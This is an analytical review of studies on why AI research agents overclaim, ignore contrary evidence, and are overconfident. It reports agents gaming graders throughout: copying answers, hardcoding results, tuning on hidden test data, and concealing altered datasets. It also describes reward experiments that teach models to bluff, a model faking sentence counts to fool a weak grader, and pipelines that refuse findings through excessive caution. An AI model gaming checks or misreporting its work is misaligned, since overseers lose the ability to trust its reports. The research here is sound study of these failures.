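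The study's instructions also help produce its most common failure. Agents were asked to review their own work but not to revise it, and the judge was told to count any flaw that an agent named but did not fix. An agent that followed instructions and found a serious flaw was therefore likely to be coded as failing. Agents were also told to save a preliminary conclusion to a file as soon as they had a first result, because automated scoring used only that file. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but it encourages agents to settle on their first finding.

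Ignored counterevidence should be a cleaner measure, because by definition the agent notices it during the analysis. But both of the team's detailed examples rely on the review the agent wrote at the end.

Some of these failures are serious regardless of the instructions. An agent running Opus 4.8 studied why a chemical reaction favours one of two mirror-image products. It reported an energy difference of 2.0 kcal/mol in its main model and exactly 0 in a control. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the control gave zero by construction, so the contrast was partly circular. It also wrote that individual estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol and that one favoured the wrong product. The agent still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and an automated grader gave the work full marks.

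As in the load-forecasting run, either weak control or training that rewarded finished reports would explain this. The log makes it unlikely that the agent couldn't recognise the problem.

In other runs, the agent missed the problem. One agent made an error in a formula for statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect, and reported 23% where the standard method gives roughly 8% to 14%. In its self-review, the agent praised this calculation as the paper's strongest contribution. Agents missed a fatal flaw in 62.8% of runs and left a known one uncorrected in 82.5%. These rates add up to 145.3%, so at least 45% of runs contained both failures. The typical agent in this study therefore has trouble detecting problems as well as correcting them.

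Self-reviews often missed real flaws but invented one in only three of the 800 runs, and the team considers even those borderline. Missing judgment should produce false alarms as well as oversights, while superficial checking or an incentive to approve finished work would produce mostly oversights. The judge may exaggerate the imbalance because its task was to find faults in the research, so it would more readily notice a fault the agent missed than one the agent made up.

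### Shortcuts and the integrity category

The integrity category looks much like the trained-incentive explanation. It includes gaming a metric, replacing the required measure with an easier one, and hiding failed results. Fei and colleagues treat these as failures to question the method, but some of the agents had clearly considered what they were doing.

One task asked the agent to learn from examples how to solve differential equations. For one equation, the task description gave the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. Its error was close to zero. Another task required the agent to search for a good way to correct errors in a quantum computer. The agent submitted a program that returned a stored answer and ran the search only if someone changed a setting, which the grader never did. A comment in the code disclosed this, and the stored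 answer had probably come from a real search earlier.

An agent running GLM-5.2 went further, calling the scoring service 128 times and keeping the settings that did best on the hidden test data.

Reinforcement learning with an automatic score could easily teach this behaviour, because a formula copied from the instructions scores as high as one learned from data. In the quantum case, the comment in the code is evidence against an intention to deceive, but an incentive to score well doesn't require that intention. Alternatively, these agents may have misunderstood the assignment. The equation-solving agent may have thought the goal was to find the solution, which would be a failure of judgment. Researchers could test this by asking the same model, in a fresh session, whether such a submission meets the task. If the answer were no, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation.

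Fei and colleagues observe that all the systems took shortcuts at similar rates, and attribute this to the lack of an outside check on methods. That explanation is closer to an incentive than to a missing mental ability, because it concerns what the agents could get away with.

The evidence that the deficit lies in the model is weaker than the number of pairings suggests. Six models ran only in Claude Code, one only in Codex and one only in Gemini CLI, so the study can't separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffold. All eight pairings also worked through the same six stages with no required revision, which could explain why they failed in similar ways.

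If a single deficit caused the main failures, their rates should also rise and fall together across models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate of uncorrected flaws, at 60%, but the highest rate of overclaiming, at 88%. It also had one of the higher rates of superficial self-review, so it may have left fewer known flaws uncorrected because it found fewer.

### Every model in both scaffolds

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for this question by running every model in both of its scaffolds. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120B in eight domains, with more than 25,000 runs in total. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution with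 simulated reagents and flame tests.

The researchers coded failures by the structure of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in a run as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and linked related steps. The researchers then defined failures as patterns in the resulting graph, such as an untested claim, which is a hypothesis that leads to no test. On a sample of 25 runs, the model agreed with human coders 95.7% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. An expert had revised the model's instructions until its labels matched the expert's own, which may partly explain the high agreement.

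The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the coded runs and made untested claims in 53%. In 71% they never updated a belief, and in 26% they revised one after evidence refuted it. They used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, these rates come from 619 runs, so the figure of 25,000 refers to the performance tests, not the coded runs.

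The 68% counts any run in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, and long runs offer many chances to do that. If an agent gathered 16 results and ignored each with a probability of 7%, the chance of at least one lapse would be

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69

The rate was also highest (82%) in procedural tasks, where the agents performed best, and lowest (60%) in tasks that depended on hypotheses. Ignoring much of the evidence therefore probably did little harm.

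Ríos-García and colleagues give the 26% as a share of all coded runs, although Science News presents it as how often agents used contradictory evidence to change their output. An agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, so measuring unwillingness to revise would require counting only the runs in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis.

Some individual runs are clearer. In one, the agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. It noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway, much as Fei and colleagues' agents reported flaws and kept their conclusions. In another, a simulation kept failing because the agent had given it the name of a folder instead of a file. The agent blamed the heating rate and never revised any of its six hypotheses through three errors. Poor control or an incentive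 to finish could explain the first run, while the second looks more like a failure to diagnose the problem.

Coding of this kind also depends on the agent writing down its reasoning. According to Science News, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's work suggests that a model's written steps may not reflect how it reaches an answer, because models trained on nonsensical steps can still answer correctly. A model could use a result without mentioning it, and the coding would count that result as ignored. The problem is smaller when a judge can compare a report with the files behind it.

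### What "the base model" leaves open

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. They reached these figures in two steps. They first gave each model multiple-choice questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain required, and estimated its ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

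Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, together with the domain, task scope, scaffold and length of the tool descriptions, to predict how often an agent would succeed. Reasoning ability, as measured by 20 to 29 questions per domain, contributed 41.4% of the explained variation, and the domain and scope contributed 30.1%. The abstract less precisely attributes the 41.4% to the base model.

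This analysis predicts success on tasks, so it doesn't explain why agents ignore evidence. The rates for ignored evidence can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's either, because all those runs used one scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues have better evidence on behaviour from 773 runs that experts annotated by hand. In those runs, most of the behaviours they tracked, such as planning, validation and hallucination, differed more between models than between scaffolds.

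A factor's share of variance also depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Sonnet 4.5. The scaffolds were two simple loops that differed mainly in how the model expressed its reasoning and requested tools, and neither forced the agent to resolve a contradiction before continuing. With the same models, scaffolds whose effects differed five times as much would have produced 25 times the variance, raising the scaffold's share from 1.5% to about 28%. The 1.5% is therefore good evidence that switching between these two loops matters little, but weak evidence that no scaffold could help.

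Ríos-García and colleagues tested one stronger intervention, starting new runs with steps copied from earlier ones. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run improved results, and steps from a failed run did little damage. On most of the tasks that depended on hypotheses, and in planning chemical syntheses, steps from a successful run helped only when they contained nearly the whole solution.

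If these agents' only problem had been leaving a bad approach, starting them on a good one should have helped more. On the harder tasks, they seem to have been unable to continue good work, which is better explained by missing knowledge or judgment than by poor control. But automatic scoring can detect a wrong answer in all of these tasks, so the result may not apply to open-ended research, where an agent can finish with a report that only looks sound.

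Even a large effect of the base model would not decide between the three explanations. "Base model" here means the finished product inside the scaffold, though researchers often use the term for a model that has only been through pretraining. The three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, differ in size, training text and reinforcement learning. A model may ignore evidence because it can't work out what the evidence implies, because it imitates papers that seldom describe a change of mind, or because training rewarded quick answers. In the analysis, all three causes would appear as an effect of the model.

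The stronger models formed more hypotheses and gathered more evidence than the weaker ones, but their reasoning had a similar structure. This counts against a simple lack of capability, because if disciplined reasoning came automatically with ability, Sonnet 4.5 should have tested and revised its beliefs in a visibly different way. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers need to train the reasoning process itself. That would be a reasonable remedy whether earlier training rewarded bad habits or merely failed to reward good ones. To find out which happened, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same scaffold and tasks.

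## Experiments that test whether agents notice their errors

When a log shows that an agent ignored a result, readers often can't tell whether the agent noticed it. Experimenters can learn more by altering the evidence themselves, because they then know exactly what the agent could have noticed.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested how an agent responds when the data it needs are missing. They used single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. One question asks which of four genes researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. They deleted that gene from the data and gave the question to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent wrote that the gene was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, calling it "the only option left". The answer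 received full marks on the benchmark.

### Withdrawn and reversed evidence

The experiment used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark of biological discovery. Zhang and Li made three altered versions of the data for each question. A null version shuffles the cells and genes and renames labels, but keeps the evidence. A withdrawn version lacks something the agent needs to answer the question, such as the key gene or the comparison group. A reversed version supports a different answer, for example because the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a muscle-cell gene, have been swapped.

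For each question, Zhang and Li preregistered a statistic that decides the answer. In the PECAM1 case, this is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also rewrote all files in one standard format, because an agent had discovered a swap during development from a file name stored in a compressed file's header.

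Every run started in a fresh sandbox without web access, with the same prompt for every version of the data. The agent gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a judgment of whether the data supported the answer fully, partially or not at all, or was inconclusive. The main figures come from three Claude models in Claude Code, with three runs each. Agents running GPT-5.6 models in Codex behaved much the same way, as did Biomni, a biology research agent.

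Null edits changed the answer no more often than running the agent again. When the evidence was gone, only 35% of runs reported that the data could not support an answer, and 84% of those still gave the original answer. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". Fei and colleagues' agents behaved similarly when they named flaws in their self-reviews but did not fix them.

This result is weaker evidence of poor control than it looks, because the agents had to pick one of the four options. An agent that reports missing data and then gives its best guess has done all that the answer format allows. Zhang and Li tested this by adding an option saying that the data were insufficient. Agents chose it in 57% of the runs with data withdrawn and never when the data were intact, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 had found that the gene TMPRSS2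 was missing and called its own answer a low-confidence extrapolation. Given the same data and the extra option, it declined to answer.

The other 65% of runs had not necessarily missed the problem either. Only 16% of all withdrawn runs claimed full support from the data, so about half reported partial support. That can be a fair description, because data showing that three of the four genes do not mark endothelial cells give some support to the fourth.

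Reversed evidence is a harder test, because the data now support a specific wrong answer. Agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping it can be sound reasoning. Rods and cones are the light-sensitive cells of the eye, and biologists know that the gene RHO is active in rods. When Zhang and Li moved its activity to cones, Sonnet 5 decided that the column was mislabelled and answered rods. Suppose the agent was 99.9% sure of rods beforehand and thought that 1% of such columns were mislabelled. By Bayes' rule, it should still give rods a probability of

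(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

This defence has limits. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs. In most runs where they kept the original answer, they also never mentioned a conflict, although a careful scientist would mention one even when distrusting the data. Yet agents claimed full support from the data in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the reversal. The agents had apparently noticed that something did not fit, which is evidence against failed detection as the explanation.

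To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without any data, accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing. With the data, accuracy barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names, which shows that they could also change their conclusions in response to evidence.

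Two explanations remain. The agents may be judging how far to trust unfamiliar data over familiar facts, or they may have a trained habit of giving the known answer. The benchmark's score would encourage that habit. In nearly nine out of ten of Zhang and Li's comparisons on reversed data, the run that followed the data scored lower than the run that ignored it. AI judges that saw the answer key made the same mistake until Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough. Training on such scores would teach models to prefer remembered answers to evidence, but the experiment can't show whether any developer has done this.

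Zhang and Li also calculated how often a correct answer passed all these tests, which required the agent to change or flag the answer when the evidence was removed and to follow the data when they were reversed. The Claude agents were right 95% of the time on the original data but met this standard in only 41% of cases. That figure is imprecise because there were only 18 questions. All the questions also have published answers, whereas a research agent usually works on something nobody has answered, so it has less to remember, though it may be just as likely to stick to its own hypothesis.

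### Claims that the agent's own data contradict

In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave coding agents a physics task in which recall matters less. The agents had a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice, where muons and electrons both produce flashes. The agents had to find out whether they could distinguish the two particles by the arrival times of the photons.

One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive very soon after the first one:

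f(W) = photons arriving within W of the first / all photons in the flash

A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its track that points its light at the detector produces a sharp initial burst. When W is one nanosecond and the particle passes 10 metres away, the share is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on this task 20 times, five times with each of four prompts, and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once each per prompt. In four of the 20 Opus runs and three of the eight Gemini runs, the agent obtained a result that held up on its own data but defended it with physics that the same data contradicted.

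With an open-ended prompt, none of the five Opus agents found a measure that worked across distances, and three made the same mistake. They calculated the fraction of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each flash's duration, got 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at 10 metres, and concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst. But the electron flashes contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few late ones, which lengthened the measured duration. If nearly all the light arrives within 12 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the flash lasts 3 nanoseconds. A single photon arriving at 100 nanoseconds extends that quarter to 25 nanoseconds, so it includes nearly all the light.

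These three agents had calculated correctly. To find the error, they would have had to question the measure itself, and none of them tried a fixed time window. Missing judgment explains this better than poor control does, because nothing in their notes showed that the conclusion was wrong. The pooled results of the three runs did contain a warning, because the difference between the particles disappeared at 25 metres.

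Another prompt contained a planted error, a background note stating that electrons have the higher share of early photons. All five Opus agents computed the share, found the opposite and rejected the note. One of them then switched to a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and justified it by claiming that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although the figure in its own table was 6.7.

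This agent had just checked someone else's claim against its data, so it was evidently able to make such a comparison, but it didn't check its own explanation the same way. Failed detection fits this better than missing judgment. However, the prompt had asked for both measures, so the agent tested the planted claim just by completing the task, and nothing prompted it to test its explanation.

Eulig's third prompt made the agents plan their plots, run the simulation, refine the plots, challenge their conclusions and link the final ones to specific results. None of the five Opus agents then defended a claim that its data contradicted, but both Gemini agents did. The procedure did not make the Opus agents much better at discovery, though. All five tried the right approach, computing a share of early photons, but four abandoned it because their windows of 5 nanoseconds or more blurred the signal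 too much to show that it worked. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same misjudgment in their agents. When the last prompt gave them the formula, all five Opus agents applied it correctly and noted where it became unreliable.

Eulig proposes an outside check that uses the agent's explanation to predict the result in a setting the agent did not use as evidence, such as another distance, and compares the prediction with the simulation. This check would have caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three would have required already knowing a good measure, which no one does in new research. Eulig designed both checks after coding the runs, so nobody knows how well they would work on new ones. One person did all the coding, and five runs per prompt can show that a failure occurs but not how common it is.

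*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) replays 31 archived runs in simulated physics worlds and reports a simpler failure to detect an error. One agent submitted a law whose predictions missed the agent's own observations by 3.7 standard deviations. With normally distributed noise, a correct law would miss by that much only about once in 4,600 cases. A program can calculate the mismatch after every experiment with almost no computation, and the paper proposes adding this check to the agent's loop.

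### Traps for research systems

If training rewards impressive results, we would expect agents to make the errors that improve their results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this by setting four traps for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects. Both ran on models that are now old.

The task was invented for the experiment so that neither system could have seen it before. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

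In the first trap, each system had to choose four datasets for testing its method from a list of 20 that had random names and ranged from easy to hard. In the runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly, but when the prompt also listed the best known score on each dataset, the share from the easiest fifth rose from 18% to 47%. An incentive to look successful would explain this shift, though the system may also have taken a high score as a sign of a good dataset.

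In the second trap, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the true rule would be marked wrong on the flipped examples, so it could not score much above 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another because it had cut down the dataset or made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose it too.

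Luo and colleagues think the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores. The systems also failed to check which data they were using when they got a perfect result, which was an obvious warning because the prompt gave a best known score of 80% or 70%.

In the third trap, the systems chose carelessly which results to report, but they didn't consistently favour the better-looking ones. This is the clearest evidence against a simple incentive to impress. The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. Luo and colleagues arranged the errors in the test data so that accuracy looked worse on one measure than on the other. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave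 the worse result. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, or replaced them with measures of its own.

In the last trap, each system had to pick the best of five finished experiments. Luo and colleagues first used experiments whose training, validation and test results all agreed, then reversed the test results so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked this experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test results makes a method look better than it is, because the best of several results is partly luck.

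This bias favours good-looking results, but it doesn't have to come from the model's training, because the developers built a selection step that shows a model the test scores and asks it to choose. A researcher with good judgment would distrust an experiment that failed in training and excelled only in the test. A better scaffold would hide the test results until the end.

Luo and colleagues also measured how easily a reader can catch such faults. For each fault, they gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They had inserted some of the faults by hand. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, flagging 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. It was right 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. If developers penalised models based on the judgment of someone who read only the paper, they would penalise honest and dishonest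 work almost equally often, so the penalty would do little to make the models more honest.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can only act on an error if it has some idea which parts of its work are wrong. Researchers test this by asking the agent to estimate its chance of success and comparing its estimates with the actual results.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps:

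ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |success rate − mean confidence|

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at three. If it predicts 30% every time, its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. It is right on average and has no idea which three tasks it solved. A second agent predicts 90% for its three successes and 80% for its seven failures. Its calibration error is

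0.3 × |1 − 0.9| + 0.7 × |0 − 0.8| = 0.59

which is terrible, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. A scaffold can easily correct the second agent by rejecting any result with a confidence below 85%. No such rule can help the first.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each of three models, one instance attempted the task and separate instances estimated its chance of success at different points. Before the attempt, the assessor could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. After the attempt, it also saw the proposed change. In another condition, the assessor was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. Each cell of the table gives overconfidence (the average estimate minus the success rate, in percentage points), followed by AUROC.

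| Model | Success rate | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35, 0.62 | +39, 0.58 | +26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77, 0.53 | +55, 0.51 | +40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37, 0.64 | +34, 0.55 | +20, 0.64 |

All the models were badly overconfident, and none could reliably tell good work from bad. AUROC was slightly lower for every model after it saw the finished code. The differences could be due to chance, since each model had only 22 to 35 successes, but more information should have brought a clear improvement.

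One task involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, an assessor estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name of an internal setting. Another assessor estimated 82% after seeing a change that looked plausible but did not work.

Estimates made during the work instead became too low. For Opus 4.5, the average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. Confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded than in those that failed, so the drop didn't help identify failures. Assessors who saw only the finished change estimated about 61%. The instructions differed between stages, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models are more confident when judging a finished product than when judging the record of how it was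 made.

Telling the assessor to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad code, 11 and 12 points, so it became more cautious without getting much better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction would have improved its calibration more. Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, which suggests that it found some real bugs, though the difference could be due to chance. In one case, the ordinary assessor gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting assessor traced the code further, found that a later function would still drop the new field, and gave it 25%. The model was able to find the error, but it did not look far enough under the ordinary instructions.

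Indiscriminate caution is harmful in research too. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests pipelines in which models criticise and try to refute scientific claims, using five models in three domains. With these pipelines, the models failed to accept many more true findings, because they answered "Uncertain" to avoid a wrong verdict. Such a pipeline may stop agents from overclaiming but also make them abandon good ideas.

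Overconfidence also appears in other long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through a task were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The calibration error of 0.46 equals the gap between these two figures, so the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level. Their confidence at the last step was better calibrated, though still too high. Early confidence was a poor guide to which runs would fail, so an agent like this cannot use its own doubts to decide when to abandon an approach.

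In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at its first step on all 64 tasks in one test. After feedback from its first action, it could tell easy tasks from hard ones fairly well. Training for calibration let it do this at the first step, but it still could not tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Cao and colleagues found the same limit on exam-style questions.

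Most of these results favour the explanation that agents fail to notice their errors over the explanation that they notice them but fail to act. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.55 can barely tell bad work from good, so it has little knowledge of errors to act on or hide. A trained incentive could still have contributed if raters' preference for confident answers pushed all the estimates so high that they no longer distinguish good work from bad. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates, for example, averaged 99% before it started.

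*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that confidence exceeds the success rate with every method it tests, but describes the estimates as useful for ranking. It suggests that agents have an incentive to justify actions they have committed to. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because Kaddour and colleagues' assessors, who had not done the work and so had no action to justify, were overconfident even before anyone had written any code.

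All of this evidence comes from tasks that can be checked against a test or an answer key, which open-ended research rarely has. The AI referee in Kirgis and colleagues' runs was similarly lenient, but two papers are too few to produce a calibration curve.

### Judging one's own work and another's

Agents may also judge work more leniently because it is their own. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro score their own and each other's code on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own code an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, a significant difference that the researchers describe as self-preference. Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%, which looks like the opposite bias.

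A simpler reading is that both judges rated GPT's code about 20 points higher, perhaps because it was better. On the full set of 100 tasks, GPT's code did succeed more often, by 35% to 22%. Suppose the judges saw the same difference in quality, q, and each added the same bonus, s, to its own work. Then

q + s = 23 and q − s = 19

so q is 21 points and s only 2. The two models may not share the same bias, and 25 tasks are few, but this comparison gives no good reason to think that models strongly favour their own code. It also can't explain the overconfidence, since each judge rated both sets of code far too highly.

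A proper test would show a model the same piece of work twice, describing it once as the model's own and once as someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* came close, but only with short reasoning problems. None of the experiments described here does this with a research report. Eulig's agents all rejected a planted claim, while one overlooked contradictions in its own. This is suggestive, but both the claims and the instructions differed.

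If a model overlooked a flaw in work labelled as its own but caught it when the same work was labelled as someone else's, that would favour poor self-monitoring or a trained incentive. If it overlooked the flaw under both labels, missing judgment would be the better explanation. The experimenter would also have to separate the effect of the label from that of the earlier reasoning, by testing both labels with the reasoning included and again with it left out.

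### Signals of error inside the model

Every experiment above relies on what agents write or choose. A model may also carry information about an error that never appears in its report. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is false or an attempt will fail. Kaddour and colleagues cite Lindsey (2026), which found that language models have a limited but working awareness of their internal states. This finding makes internal signals of error plausible, but the study did not test research agents.

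An experiment could compare a probe with the agent's stated confidence on the same runs. If the probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85 and stated confidence reached only 0.55, the model would contain information about its errors that it did not report. That would be evidence against missing knowledge, but it would not show whether the model is unable to use the information, which is a monitoring problem, or whether training has discouraged it from expressing doubt. Comparing versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish these two explanations. If the probe did equally well on both versions but stated confidence became less informative after training, the incentive explanation would gain support. If the probe did no better than stated confidence, failed detection would be more likely, though a better probe might still find information about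 the errors.

The probe could also appear to detect errors when it had learned only to recognise hard tasks, because agents fail those more often. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. Even the calibration-trained agent's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing between such attempts.

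## Experiments that change what models are rewarded for

A training experiment can show whether rewards cause these failures, which a comparison between finished models can't. Researchers make several copies of one model, train each copy on the same tasks with a different reward, and measure how often each one fails. If the failure rates differ, the rewards caused the difference. It is harder to tell whether the reward changed how the model uses its knowledge or taught it something it didn't know.

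### When a bluff pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models on tasks where one answer earns a reward without any check. In the programming version, the model reads a short Python function and decides whether it works. Half the functions contain a deliberate bug. The answer "correct" earns b points even when the function is buggy, so the model can earn points by bluffing. The answer "buggy" earns r points only if the model also gives an input on which the function fails, which a program tests.

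If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, reporting the bug earns p × r on average. Honesty pays better than bluffing when

pr / b > 1

One model found failing inputs 73.5% of the time before this training. If a valid report earns 1 point and a bluff earns 0.6, the model's expected reward for honesty is about 1.2 times its reward for bluffing. Raising the reward for a bluff to 0.8 lowers that ratio to about 0.9, so bluffing earns more.

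The models mostly learned what the formula predicts. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time, while a low enough ratio led to that result in six of the seven.

Close to the threshold, the result also depended on whether the model could get more reward by improving. In a logic task, the model had to decide whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. It initially justified 77% of its honest answers correctly, and at a ratio of 0.95 it needed to reach about 81% for honesty to be rewarded more than bluffing. In all four runs with a real checker, the model bluffed more at first but recovered, and by the end it was honest in 68% to 85% of the relevant cases. Four control runs rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving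 did not increase it, and the model collapsed into bluffing in all four runs.

In the same experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to one model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. After training had made the model bluff, the same probe could still read the right answer. The reward had changed what the model reported but left its knowledge in place, as the incentive explanation predicts.

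Rewards can also cause the opposite error. When the reward for reporting bugs was three times the reward for bluffing, the two programming models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct. In a third task, on school mathematics, "I don't know" always earned a reward, and when that reward was large enough, the model stopped attempting most of the problems. Trained incentives could therefore explain why agents sometimes give up too early, as well as why they overclaim.

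Earlier training also affects how honest a model is. On a harder version of the logic task, a model trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. The same model stayed at least 67% honest at that ratio if it had first been trained under a more generous reward. Knowing a developer's current reward may therefore not be enough to predict the model's behaviour.

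Bottman and Oblomkov chose these rewards to favor bluffing, so their results show that training can produce the failure, but not that it did so in any commercial model. The models were also much smaller than the ones that run research agents, and each task required a single answer.

### A second output with its own reward

A developer can't remove every flaw from the reward for a model's main answer, but it can have the model produce another output and reward that separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

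The model first answers the user as usual, and training scores the answer on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. A system message then prompts the model for a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

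*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the argument with a programming task. An honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the model gets more reward on average by hacking. Suppose the grader of confessions is just as easy to fool, so a false denial also succeeds 50% of the time. Confessing still brings more reward if the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time. The grader is likely to do so because the model only has to point to the hack, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

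If the grader accepts true confessions 90% of the time, and each success earns 1 point, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Main answer | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports honestly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hacks and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Hacks and admits it | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The separation is essential because if the model lost its main reward by admitting the hack, hacking and confessing would earn only 0.9, and denial would earn more. But the separation also means that hacking remains the best policy for the main answer, so OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

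OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak model to grade both the main answers and the confessions. In one task, the model being trained had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. It had written in its reasoning that the counts "may not be exact". As training continued, the grader caught fewer of the failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate and by the end reported nearly 100% of the failures.

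This is good evidence that a model can learn to exploit a weak grader in one output and be honest with the same grader in another. But OpenAI would need a run with the same weak grader and no reward for confessing to show that the confession reward caused the rise in honesty. Honesty might instead have risen because the model became better at checking sentence lengths, or more willing to try.

### What goes unconfessed

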